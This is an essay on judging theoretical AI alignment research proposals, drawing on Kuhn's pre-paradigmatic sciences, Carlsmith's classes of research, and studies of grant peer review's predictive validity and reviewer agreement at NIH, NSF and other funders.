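# Evaluating theoretical alignment research proposals when outcomes cannot be checked quickly

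## Why proposals in alignment theory are hard to judge

AI alignment researchers study how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. This description comes from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies AI risks and funds research. Many alignment researchers run experiments on current models. Others rely mainly on mathematics and argument, and their work is called theoretical alignment research.

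Governments, foundations and AI companies fund theoretical alignment research, and they have to choose among proposals years before anyone can know which were worth the money. In some cases nobody will ever know. A drug trial measures how many patients recover, but proving a theorem about AI systems that nobody has built yet doesn't show whether the theorem will ever make a real system safer.

### What the theorists do

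Agent foundations is among the most abstract areas of alignment research. Its researchers want a mathematical account of agents (systems that pursue goals) that applies whatever the agent is made of. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems. Altair sees no use for experiments here because powerful artificial agents don't exist yet, building one to study it could be fatal, and today's models don't show the behaviour in question. Researchers in the area are also still working out which mathematical objects to study, so a proposal may be a request for funding to look for a definition.

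Debate is a scheme for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Theorists look for rules under which the honest side wins even against a very skilled liar. Many of the alignment questions on UK AISI's research agenda concern debate and related supervision methods.

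Formal explanations of what a network computes are a third example. A model might do something terrible so rarely that random testing would not catch it. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, listed one response among its favourite topics in a 2025 guide for applicants. Researchers would use the structure of the network's internal activity to estimate the probability of a rare output directly. The guide compares this with nuclear power plants and rockets, which people trust because of validated theories more than trial and error. If the approach works, nobody has to understand the network in full detail.

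### How a grant panel works

A panel is a group of experts who score proposals for a funder. Typically, two or more reviewers read a proposal and score it separately, often on several criteria. The panel then meets, the reviewers explain their scores, and members revise their scores or vote. Staff rank the proposals by average score and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. The funding line is the score or rank at which that happens.

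The Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025, ran a variant of this in two stages. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first had up to 500 words to state a problem and how they would solve it, and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline. UK AISI assessed these statements on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (tangible outputs and a way to get them to someone who would use them) and the strength of the team and its budget. The first results were due one week after the deadline. UK AISI reported that it received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants refined their plans with the institute's help, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. So roughly 700 applications were rejected on the short statement, and 41 on a full proposal.

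At the end of a grant, the researchers submit a report, and the project team checks whether they delivered the agreed outcomes. This check is sensible, but the funder can't use it to judge whether those outcomes mattered.

People who study review panels mostly measure two properties. Predictive validity is how strongly review scores are associated with what the research later achieves. Inter-reviewer agreement, or reliability, is how similarly different reviewers score the same proposal. Agreement is much easier to measure because it needs only the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, since reviewers who all make the same mistake will also agree. Measuring predictive validity requires deciding what counts as an achievement, and people in alignment theory disagree about that too.

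### A field without agreed standards

The usual word for this condition is "pre-paradigmatic", which comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Paradigms also give reviewers a standard, because scientists measure the quality of a new solution against the accepted examples of good work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*.

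Before a field has its first paradigm, it has only competing schools. Kuhn writes that such periods are full of deep debates over which methods, problems and standards of solution are legitimate, and that these debates do more to define the schools than to produce agreement. One of his examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. One group of experimenters treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental, and put off work on conduction for as long as they could. Another group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Some of them had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win the field over to a single theory.

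A grant panel in 1740 with a majority from the attraction school would probably have given a low score to an applicant who wanted to put electricity in a bottle, and the panel might well have been unanimous.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from the agent-foundations research group Dovetail, reports that people often use Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic" for both agent foundations and alignment more generally, because researchers share no accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail thinks they do agree on the cluster of problems that need a paradigm. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) similarly says that a shared goal holds the field together, rather than a shared methodology as in other fields.

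Alignment researchers may not even share a goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three aims in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*: systems that reliably do the task they are given, systems that don't worsen harmful social trends, and systems that don't take over. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors serves the first two, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Jha and colleagues want conferences to set up separate reviewer pools for the different aims. Their argument covers alignment as a whole, but theorists working in one area of it may share an aim and still disagree about much else.

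Kuhn described early sciences as divided among competing schools, but he exempted mathematics because its first firm paradigms date from prehistory. Theorists who prove theorems about AI agents inherit its standards of proof, so even those from opposing camps can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. But they have no agreed way to tell whether the theorem was worth proving.

The replies to Altair's essay are a fair sample of that dispute. One reader argued that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. The reader also asked why we should expect a theory of agency to hold for the first dangerous system if we can learn nothing from it about humans or current AI models, which are both available for testing. Altair had drawn a comparison with Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without running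 experiments. The reader replied that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly. Another commenter defended the theorists, arguing that relativity and information theory came from thought experiments and mathematics, and that a low success rate can be fine when the successes are that large. None of the three made a mathematical error that somebody else could point to, so a panel with all of them on it would have to average their scores.

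### Three ways of checking research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a useful account of why arguments like this one don't end. He asks which kinds of alignment research people could hand over to AI systems. The answer depends on whether people can recognise good research, which funders also need to do.

Carlsmith sorts research by the tools available for evaluating it. The easiest case is "number go up", where the only question is whether a clear metric improved. Next is "normal science", a phrase of Kuhn's that Carlsmith uses more loosely. It can be checked by experiment, which tests a hypothesis's predictions against data, or by the formal methods mathematicians and logicians use to verify proofs. Last is "conceptual research", where neither check helps much. People think about the question, argue and arrive at a view, but never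 get to see the answer. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

Whether a proposal counts as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense depends on which checks a reviewer can use at the time of the decision, not on whether the work involves deep thought or a laboratory. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. The classification also depends on the date. Carlsmith lists the original 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual work, but says it would have counted as empirical if models good enough to test it had existed at the time.

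Formal methods can check only part of a theoretical alignment proposal, as Carlsmith discusses in a footnote. They can settle whether a theorem is true. But much of the value of formal work in alignment is supposed to come from expressing an intuitive idea in precise terms, and no formal method can establish that the precise version captures the idea. Suppose a theorist defines deception and proves that a certain training method never produces a deceptive system. A referee can check every line of the proof, but whether the definition covers the behaviour people fear is a conceptual question, which the referee still has to think through.

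Carlsmith calls the human record of evaluating conceptual work pretty weak, though not worthless, with widespread and persistent disagreements. Analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good but disagree about which answers are right. Reviewers on a grant panel could likewise give consistent marks for quality, even if those marks would be a poor guide to whether the proposals are right. Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide describes the risks from powerful AI as extremely hard to reason well about. It invites conceptual research that would help people think more clearly about them, but sets a high bar for such proposals without explaining why.

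Experiments don't remove the difficulty either. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment researchers must show that a system will not fail badly, even in conditions nobody tested, whereas most AI researchers only have to show that a system can do something. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The study is very small and used a single coder, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%. The sample also contained no theory papers. Still, if outside checks are rare where experiments are possible, a funder of theory shouldn't count on other people to check the work.

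### Four questions about one proposal

When a reviewer gives a theoretical proposal a single score, that number mixes the answers to four questions.

Before the grant, reviewers have to estimate how likely the researcher is to prove what the proposal promises. Afterwards, mathematicians can check whether the proof is correct, and they are good at this.

Specialists can usually tell how hard a result was to produce. Difficulty is evidence of the researcher's skill, and it helps in judging whether somebody else would have produced the result anyway. But difficulty alone adds nothing to safety, because a theorem can be very hard to prove and still apply only to systems that nobody will ever build.

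To judge whether a proposal is relevant, a panel has to estimate whether the result, if the researcher obtains it, would help make real AI systems safer. Making this relevance judgement is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, and the panel has to do it in an afternoon.

To judge whether anyone will use a proposal's results in time, a reviewer has to forecast how fast AI will advance and what its developers will be willing to adopt.

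UK AISI's criteria address all four, but somewhat indirectly. Its relevance criterion mainly covers whether a proposal fits the fund's objectives and research priorities and states its problem clearly. A proposal could do both and still rely on assumptions that no real system satisfies.

An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to judge the questions separately. Suppose a researcher proposes to prove a theorem about AI agents. A reviewer gives a probability of 0.5 that the researcher proves the theorem, 0.1 that its assumptions fit real systems if it is proved, and 0.3 that developers use it in time if both of those happen. Difficulty needs no separate factor because the 0.5 already accounts for it. The chance that the grant helps is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5%, which may be good value if the benefit is large enough. Two other reviewers, a sceptic and an enthusiast, might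 disagree with this one only about the assumptions.

| Reviewer (invented) | Theorem proved | Assumptions fit real systems | Used in time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| First reviewer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Enthusiast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

The sceptic's and the enthusiast's overall estimates differ by a factor of fifteen. Both think the assumptions probably don't fit, so they might talk for a while before noticing that they disagree. Two reviewers who put the chance of a proof at 0.4 and 0.6 would differ by a factor of only 1.5.

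Averaging the two estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on which average the funder uses. The ordinary mean of 0.003 and 0.045 is 0.024, eight times the sceptic's figure. The geometric mean, which treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equal errors, is about 0.012, half the ordinary mean. A panel that scores proposals from one to five has made a similar choice without discussing it.

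If the grant goes ahead and the researcher proves the theorem, the probability of a proof rises from 0.5 to 1 for everybody. The sceptic's estimate rises to 0.006 and the enthusiast's to 0.09. The estimates still differ by a factor of fifteen, because the proof provides no evidence about real systems.

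## Do review scores predict what funded research achieves?

Medical funders can look back over decades of scored proposals and count what came of them, which funders of alignment theory mostly can't do. Much of the best-known evidence on whether review scores predict results comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and nearly all of it measures achievement by publications and citations. It shows that scores help somewhat in predicting which grants will do well, mostly at the very top of the ranking, but are a poor guide to how any single grant will do.

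NIH calls its standard project grant an R01. Three reviewers score each application. The full panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half, and every panel member gives each of those applications a final score. NIH turns the average into a percentile, which ranks the application against others the same panel reviewed. Lower is better, so an application at the 5th percentile scored better than about 95% of them.

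### The largest study

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, matched these percentiles to the output of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years of its approval, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers.

If researchers at famous universities get more citations, a panel could predict citations by ranking the universities, without reading the applications. A simple correlation between scores and citations therefore wouldn't show that reviewers had learned anything from the applications. To address this, Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel in the same year, then controlled for more and more facts about the applicant. If the scores still predicted output, the reviewers had probably noticed something that wasn't on the applicant's CV.

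The table gives the drop in output for a score one standard deviation worse, which among funded grants is about ten percentile points.

| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, university, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

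The applicant's publication record accounts for about a quarter of the link between review scores and citations, and the other facts about the applicant hardly change it, so reviewers seem to add some information beyond these facts. But the data may leave out other things about applicants, such as their reputation among colleagues, that could attract both good scores and citations.

Scores predicted the biggest successes a little better than ordinary output. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1% for their year, 22% fewer in the top 0.1%, and 14% fewer patents. This is evidence against the common complaint that panels penalize the projects most likely to have a large impact, at least among projects that got funded.

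Most of the predictive power of review scores is at the top of the ranking. Grants with percentiles near 0 produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than grants near the 10th percentile. Such papers are so rare that this doubles the average number. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was 0.0004. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, finds the doubling unimpressive, because an accurate panel might have picked out proposals ten times as likely as the average to produce a hit.

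Li and Agha found no sign that panels improved on what applicants' CVs already showed when screening out work that hardly anyone would cite. They also found that the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50 did better than their scores suggested. NIH staff had overruled the panels to fund these grants, and seem to have chosen well.

### A reanalysis of the same grants

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. NIH's funding cutoffs seldom went beyond the 20th percentile, and in some institutes they had been close to the 10th for years. After setting aside the weak applications, a panel has to choose among those in this range.

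Within that range, the percentile explained less than 1% of the variation in output (an r² of 0.0078, or a correlation of about 0.09). Grants at the 2nd percentile or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but citations differed little between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. When Fang and colleagues split the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half, the average percentiles were 9.2 and 9.9. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

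They summarised this with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half, counting ties as half. The NIH panels got 0.54, where a perfect panel would get 1 and a coin toss 0.5.

### Why both can be right

These results can both be true, although people have cited them on opposite sides of the argument about peer review. Li and Agha estimated how the average number of citations changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues measured how well the score sorts individual grants. A real difference in averages can be almost useless for sorting grants if their individual results vary enough.

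Citation counts vary widely between grants. The median grant in Li and Agha's data received 116 citations and the mean grant 291, with a standard deviation of 574, because a few grants received very large numbers. In Fang and colleagues' fitted line, citations fall by 9.6 for each percentile point, so two grants ten points apart differ by 96 citations on average. That difference is larger than the effect Li and Agha reported and about a third of the mean, but only a sixth of a standard deviation. The pattern is clear across 100,000 grants but would be hard to see when comparing two applications.

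Different numbers matter to funders and applicants. A funder that cares about total output should welcome 15% more citations if reviewing is cheap enough, even though many individual choices will turn out wrong. An applicant at the 12th percentile who loses to one at the 10th has good reason to think the order was close to arbitrary.

Fang and colleagues' own explanations for the disagreement are less convincing. One was that Li and Agha had included many grants with poor percentiles that NIH wouldn't fund today. A literature review on the blog Nintil points out that Li and Agha's curves are steep among the good scores too, so dropping the poor ones wouldn't flatten them. Another was that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding lines became stricter, so newer grants would have better scores and more citations regardless of how well reviewers judged them. This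 could distort a raw correlation, but Li and Agha's main estimates compare grants from the same year.

Clancy's best guess is that the two studies got different results because they used different statistical models. Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, which let a few very large values dominate, whereas Li and Agha modelled proportional differences. Clancy thinks the proportional approach suits such skewed data better, but adds that the scores aren't very informative in either analysis.

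*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) offers a third reading: panels may be able to recognise the top 2% and the underperformers, but not to rank applications between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where funding lines usually fall. The claim about underperformers is weaker, because Li and Agha found no special ability to screen out little-cited work and neither analysis includes any rejected applications.

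### Money and averages

Better-scored applicants also tend to get more money, and Li and Agha's main estimates don't adjust for this. Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, examined this issue in 6,873 new heart-research grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. Fang and colleagues report that an earlier study of 1,492 grants at the same institute, by Danthi and colleagues (2014), found no correlation between review-score percentile and either publications or citations.

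Lauer and colleagues counted "top-10% articles", meaning papers with more citations than 90% of papers of the same type, topic and year. The 6,873 grants produced 62,468 articles, and 22% of these were in the top 10%, more than twice the average rate. Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more top-10% articles, but the area under the curve was only 0.52, meaning that the more successful of two grants had the better percentile 52% of the time. When Lauer and colleagues divided the number of top-10% articles by the money spent, the association with percentile disappeared.

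So larger budgets may explain some of the apparent foresight of NIH panels, though it's hard to know how much. Measuring output per dollar tends to favour small grants if the second million buys less than the first, and a funder with a fixed number of good researchers to support may care more about output per project.

Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) reported a much stronger relationship outside NIH in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*. They studied a biomedical programme whose funder they could not name. Between 1999 and 2006 it received 2,063 applications and funded 227 of them, or 11%. Reviewers scored applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. Gallo and colleagues adjusted each grant's citations for the age of its papers and reported that the score explained 44% of the variation in these adjusted citations.

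The 44% looks suspiciously high next to the 1% at NIH. Gallo and colleagues averaged all the grants that had the same score, which turned 227 grants into 21 points, and then fitted a line through the points. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual grants, which are what make prediction hard. In a simpler test, they compared individual grants scoring 1.7 or better with the rest. The difference was statistically significant, but the test result corresponds to roughly 3% of the variation. They had left out one grant with an excellent score and an extraordinary number of citations. Including it would have strengthened the trend.

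In this programme, 30% of the grants produced 89% of the citation impact. Gallo and colleagues suggest that funders might do better to make more, smaller awards, since that gives them more chances of funding one of the rare successes. Total citation impact did grow fivefold from 2001 to 2006 on a flat budget, while the number of awards rose from 34 to 46. But applications also tripled over those years, so the growth may have come from having better proposals to choose from.

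### What a sample of funded grants hides

Every study described so far could measure results only for the projects that got money, even though reviewers score all the applications. If panels are good at rejecting hopeless proposals, these studies cannot show it, because proposals that nobody funded have no citation record.

Statisticians call this distortion range restriction. A correlation weakens when the sample covers only a narrow band of cases. Suppose scores and the eventual value of research are both scaled to a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants. The score accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in value, and everything else accounts for 0.75.

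Now the funder supports only the top fifth by score. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among the winners is about 0.47 instead of 1, and their variance is about 0.22. The score's contribution to the variance in value falls to 0.25 × 0.22 = 0.055, while everything else (luck, skill, rival laboratories) still contributes 0.75. The score's share is therefore 0.055 / 0.805, or about 7%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.26. The reviewers are as good as before, but the sample no longer includes the easy comparisons between proposals with very different scores.

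*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a screening test that the psychologist Thorndike developed for pilots. Scores on the test had a correlation of 0.64 with completing flight school, but the correlation was only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

Correcting for the restricted range of scores would raise Fang and colleagues' correlation from about 0.09 among the top 20% to about 0.19 in the whole pool of applicants. That is still weak, and the estimate may be unreliable. The correction assumes that a given difference in score predicts the same difference in outcome among rejected applications as among funded ones, but nobody has observed what the rejected ones would have achieved. The same formula also fits Thorndike's case poorly, predicting a fall from 0.64 to about 0.34 when the correlation actually fell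 to 0.18.

Lindner and Nakamura argue that studies of funded grants cannot test the validity of review scores at all, which is a stronger objection than a weakened correlation. They examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4%. Of the funded applications, 97% were at the 30th percentile or better. NIH funded few applications with worse scores, including fewer than one in 32 between the 35th and 40th percentiles. Staff picked the ones they thought stood out, so these grants should do better than their scores suggest, which makes the scores look less informative than they are.

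NIH also negotiates with applicants after the review. Projects with weaker scores had larger cuts to their budgets and durations, and waited longer for the award. During that wait, an applicant can fix a design or drop a bad experiment, but the score still describes the original proposal. These changes could push the correlation in either direction, because a better design helps the weakly scored projects and a smaller budget hurts them.

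Both authors worked at the NIH office that runs most of the agency's peer review, so they had an interest in concluding that the studies unfavorable to peer review proved nothing. Their argument is still sound, and it applies equally to the favorable studies. Li and Agha acknowledge that they can't directly assess whether NIH rejects applications with high potential. They think it unlikely because better scores went with better results among funded grants, but this extrapolates from funded applications to rejected ones.

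Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would fund projects at random across the entire range of scores. They knew of no funder that had run one. The funder would have to knowingly pay for some proposals that reviewers thought were bad, which is hard to explain to a legislature or a donor.

Journals partly avoid this problem because the papers they reject are usually published elsewhere. Clancy describes a study by Card and DellaVigna (2020) of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports a similar pattern for papers rejected by a computer-science conference. These results suggest that reviewers' judgements are informative about rejected papers as well as accepted ones, although these reviewers could read a finished paper,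 while a grant panel has only a plan.

### An accident of the 2009 stimulus

In February 2009 the US Congress passed an economic stimulus package that gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used part of the money to fund applications that reviewers had rated as worthwhile but that had fallen below the funding line. Researchers could therefore study the results of some projects that would normally have gone unfunded.

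Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared 165 of these stimulus grants at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute with 458 regular grants that had met the funding cutoff in the same year. After adjusting citations for subject, article type and year, they found a median of 2.15 per million dollars spent for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the regular ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.61).

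This is the best-known evidence that projects just below a funding line are as good as those above it, but it doesn't establish that, as Wang also notes.

The study was too small to rule out a difference a funder would care about. The middle half of the stimulus grants ranged from 0.73 to 4.68, so the study could easily have missed a true gap of 10% or 15% in either direction. To show that two groups are equal, researchers have to say in advance how small a gap would count as equal and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

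Dividing by dollars probably helped the stimulus grants as well. They received a median of $1.03 million over 3.0 years, against $1.87 million over 4.9 years for the regular grants. Danthi and colleagues counted publications up to May 2014, when many of the regular grants from 2009 would have only just finished, so the calculation included the full cost of those grants but missed some of their papers. Before dividing by dollars, the regular grants had more publications, about 8.5 each compared with 6.0.

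NIH staff selected the stimulus grants non-randomly from applications that had already impressed reviewers, so the grants' performance is no evidence about proposals far below the funding cutoff and only weak evidence about the typical near miss.

Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, studied the same stimulus across all of NIH and found the opposite. NIH funded 3,869 stimulus projects in the 2009 fiscal year alone. In the published version, as Nintil quotes it, regular projects had 12.5% more citation impact per dollar than stimulus projects. Clancy adds that a regular project had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5%, compared with 4% for a stimulus project. The two groups were equally likely to publish nothing.

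The larger sample probably deserves more weight, and the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A 12.5% gap on a median of about 2 is 0.25, which Danthi and colleagues were unlikely to detect among grants that varied so much. Park and colleagues also compared all the projects above the funding line with a batch from below it. The projects above the line include the outstanding applications that panels are best at recognising, so the gap between the last project funded and the first one rejected may be much smaller than 12.5%.

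Park and colleagues found that the difference between regular and stimulus projects almost vanished after they adjusted for facts such as team size, recent grant money and the university's record with NIH. A funder using those facts alone might have made nearly the same selection. This seems to conflict with Li and Agha's finding that scores still predicted output after similar adjustments, but Li and Agha had the percentile of every grant, while Park and colleagues only knew which side of the funding line a project had been on.

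### NIH withdraws its funding lines

NIH has now changed its policy, partly because of this literature. Some of its institutes used to publish a funding line in advance, but NIH no longer allows this under a strategy announced in November 2025 (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 it also proposed to stop releasing the scores (NIH, *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). Reviewers would score applications as before, but applicants, staff and institute directors would see only one of three labels: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. The working group behind the proposal had reviewed studies of how well scores predict outcomes, and it started from the view that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". NIH took comments until October 13, 2026.

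That description of the scores is right, but the labels don't fit the evidence very well. Little would be lost by hiding the differences between the 5th and 15th percentiles, but the labels would also hide the difference between the 1st percentile and the 24th. The top of the ranking is the only place where both Li and Agha (the first paper) and Fang and colleagues (the second) find scores predictive. A label for the top 2% or 3% would have kept most of the useful information.

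The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected on similar grounds. It conceded that scores may not distinguish between closely ranked applications, but argued that they can still show a consequential difference between those near the top and those near the bottom of a group. It also warned that hiding the scores would shift influence towards administrative priorities and make it harder to see when officials had departed from the reviewers' judgement. The society represents researchers who apply for this money, but its point about accountability holds regardless. If nobody outside the review office can see the scores, outsiders will also find it harder to repeat the studies in this section.

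### What citations measure

All these results depend on citations being a reasonable stand-in for the value of research. Researchers use citations even in medicine, where patients' health is a natural measure of value. Li and Agha would have liked to link grants to health and survival, but found it too difficult.

Lindner and Nakamura think citations are a poor measure of what research achieves. Scientists often cite a paper because it helps to persuade readers, so striking positive results get more citations than equally relevant studies that found no effect. Citations seem to measure attention more than quality, and some papers with over 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong or impossible to reproduce. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, wrote that citations reflect how useful a source is to those who cite it, not its quality or impact.

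Random noise in an outcome measure pulls any correlation towards zero, as Clancy notes, which can make reviewers look worse than they are. But other researchers have found stronger predictors of citations despite the same noise, so noise can't fully explain the reviewers' weak results. Reviewers may also be judging something other than how often a paper will be cited. Clancy describes Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016), which found no significant relationship between review scores and citations for 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*. The reviewers had mostly commented on the soundness of the argument or given general impressions. Only 6% of their negative comments concerned the choice of topic, which must strongly affect how many people cite a paper.

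Citations can also make reviewers look better at judging research than they are, because panel members belong to the same community as the people who will later cite the work and share their tastes. If the attraction school had run a grant panel in 1740, its members would also have cited the work they funded. Their scores would then have predicted citations very well, even if that work had contributed nothing to the discovery of the Leyden jar.

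Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that highly novel papers tend to win recognition late. A study that measures recognition for only a few years will therefore underrate a panel that backed novel work and overrate one that avoided it. Li and Agha tracked the newest grants in their data for about five years after the award, and Danthi and colleagues had a similar follow-up period.

Mathematics papers also gather citations slowly, so a five-year count would be an even weaker measure of what a grant for proving theorems achieved. The NIH grants and those in Gallo and colleagues' programme were all or overwhelmingly biomedical, and they came from fields with many potential citers. A theorem in agent foundations has a small audience, mostly people who already think the subject worth studying. Frequent citations from them are some evidence that the theorem is interesting or useful to other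 theorists, but its assumptions may still not fit any real AI system.

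## How far reviewers agree with one another

Studies of reviewer agreement avoid the trouble with citations and can include unfunded proposals. In most of these studies, roughly a fifth to a third of the variation in individual reviewers' scores reflects differences between proposals that other reviewers would also see. The rest depends on who reviewed them. A handful of reviewers can still separate strong proposals from weak ones, but near the funding cutoff the choice of reviewers often decides the result.

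### Measuring agreement

Suppose a very large number of reviewers scored every proposal. Each proposal would have an average score, and these averages would vary between proposals with some variance V. Individual scores would also scatter around each proposal's average, with variance E. The intraclass correlation of a single review is

r = V / (V + E).

It is 1 if all reviewers give a proposal the same score, and 0 if the scores contain no trace of which proposal the reviewer was reading. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as good, according to Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*

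Averaging several reviews helps because the reviewers' departures from the average opinion partly cancel. If these departures are independent, averaging k reviews leaves V alone and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is then

R = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. Take r = 0.2, so that V is 0.2 and E is 0.8 of the total. With 4 reviewers, E shrinks to 0.2 and the reliability rises to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. With 16 reviewers, E shrinks to 0.05 and the reliability is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. So the first three extra reviewers add 0.3, and it takes another twelve to add 0.3 again.

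The formula can also be solved for r, giving r = R / (k − (k − 1)R). If two separate panels score the same proposals, the correlation between their average scores is an estimate of R, so experiments that reported their results in different ways can be compared.

### Sending proposals to new reviewers

The classic experiment is *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), by Cole, Cole and Simon. They took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided on, 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of the proposals in each field. The researchers sent each proposal to about four new reviewers. Funding the half with the highest new scores would have reversed NSF's decision in 25% of cases. They concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on which reviewers happen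 to be chosen.

Coin tosses would have reversed 50% of the decisions in a sample like this, so 25% is halfway between chance and perfect consistency. In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, Harnad (1985) called the talk of luck hyperbole. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, and counting reversals only restated those correlations more dramatically. NSF's officers also read the reviewers' comments before deciding, and their pool wasn't split evenly between funded and rejected proposals. Harnad has a point about the word "luck", since a reviewer may have good reasons for disliking a proposal, but the distinction makes little difference to the applicant. Applying the formula in reverse to a correlation of 0.6 between averages of four reviewers gives an r of about 0.3.

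In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) reanalysed the scores that panels of 7 to 13 members had given 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. For each proposal, they simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random, with repeats, from the members' scores. In these simulations, 59% of the 620 funded proposals sometimes fell below the funding line. Only 255 of the 2,705 proposals were always funded, and 1,662 never were.

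The 59% includes grants that were fairly safe, because a grant counted as "sometimes funded" if even one simulated panel put it on the other side of the line. But the simulation left out an important source of variation, since every simulated panel consisted of people who had sat through the same discussion, led by the same one or two spokespeople. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than the simulated ones did.

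Most direct measurements of r are somewhat lower than the NSF figure. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two panels review the same 65 medical proposals to the Academy of Finland, and the reliability was about 0.23, according to the literature review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* Jerrim and de Vries (2020) analysed some 15,000 reviews of about 4,000 proposals to Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and found a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of the same proposal. Applicants there could nominate a reviewer, and these nominees gave generous scores that did not correlate with the independent reviewers' scores. Hesselberg and colleagues found values from 0.18 to 0.29 in almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. To reach a reliability of 0.75, the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application, but they were using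 3 to 5.

### Agreement among good proposals

The lowest agreement figures come from a study of NIH grant review. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications and found no agreement on their quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

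Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had a much larger sample. They recruited 412 scientists and obtained about 26 reviews for each of 48 NIH applications. They estimated that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. That puts r, the reliability of a single reviewer, at about 0.08.

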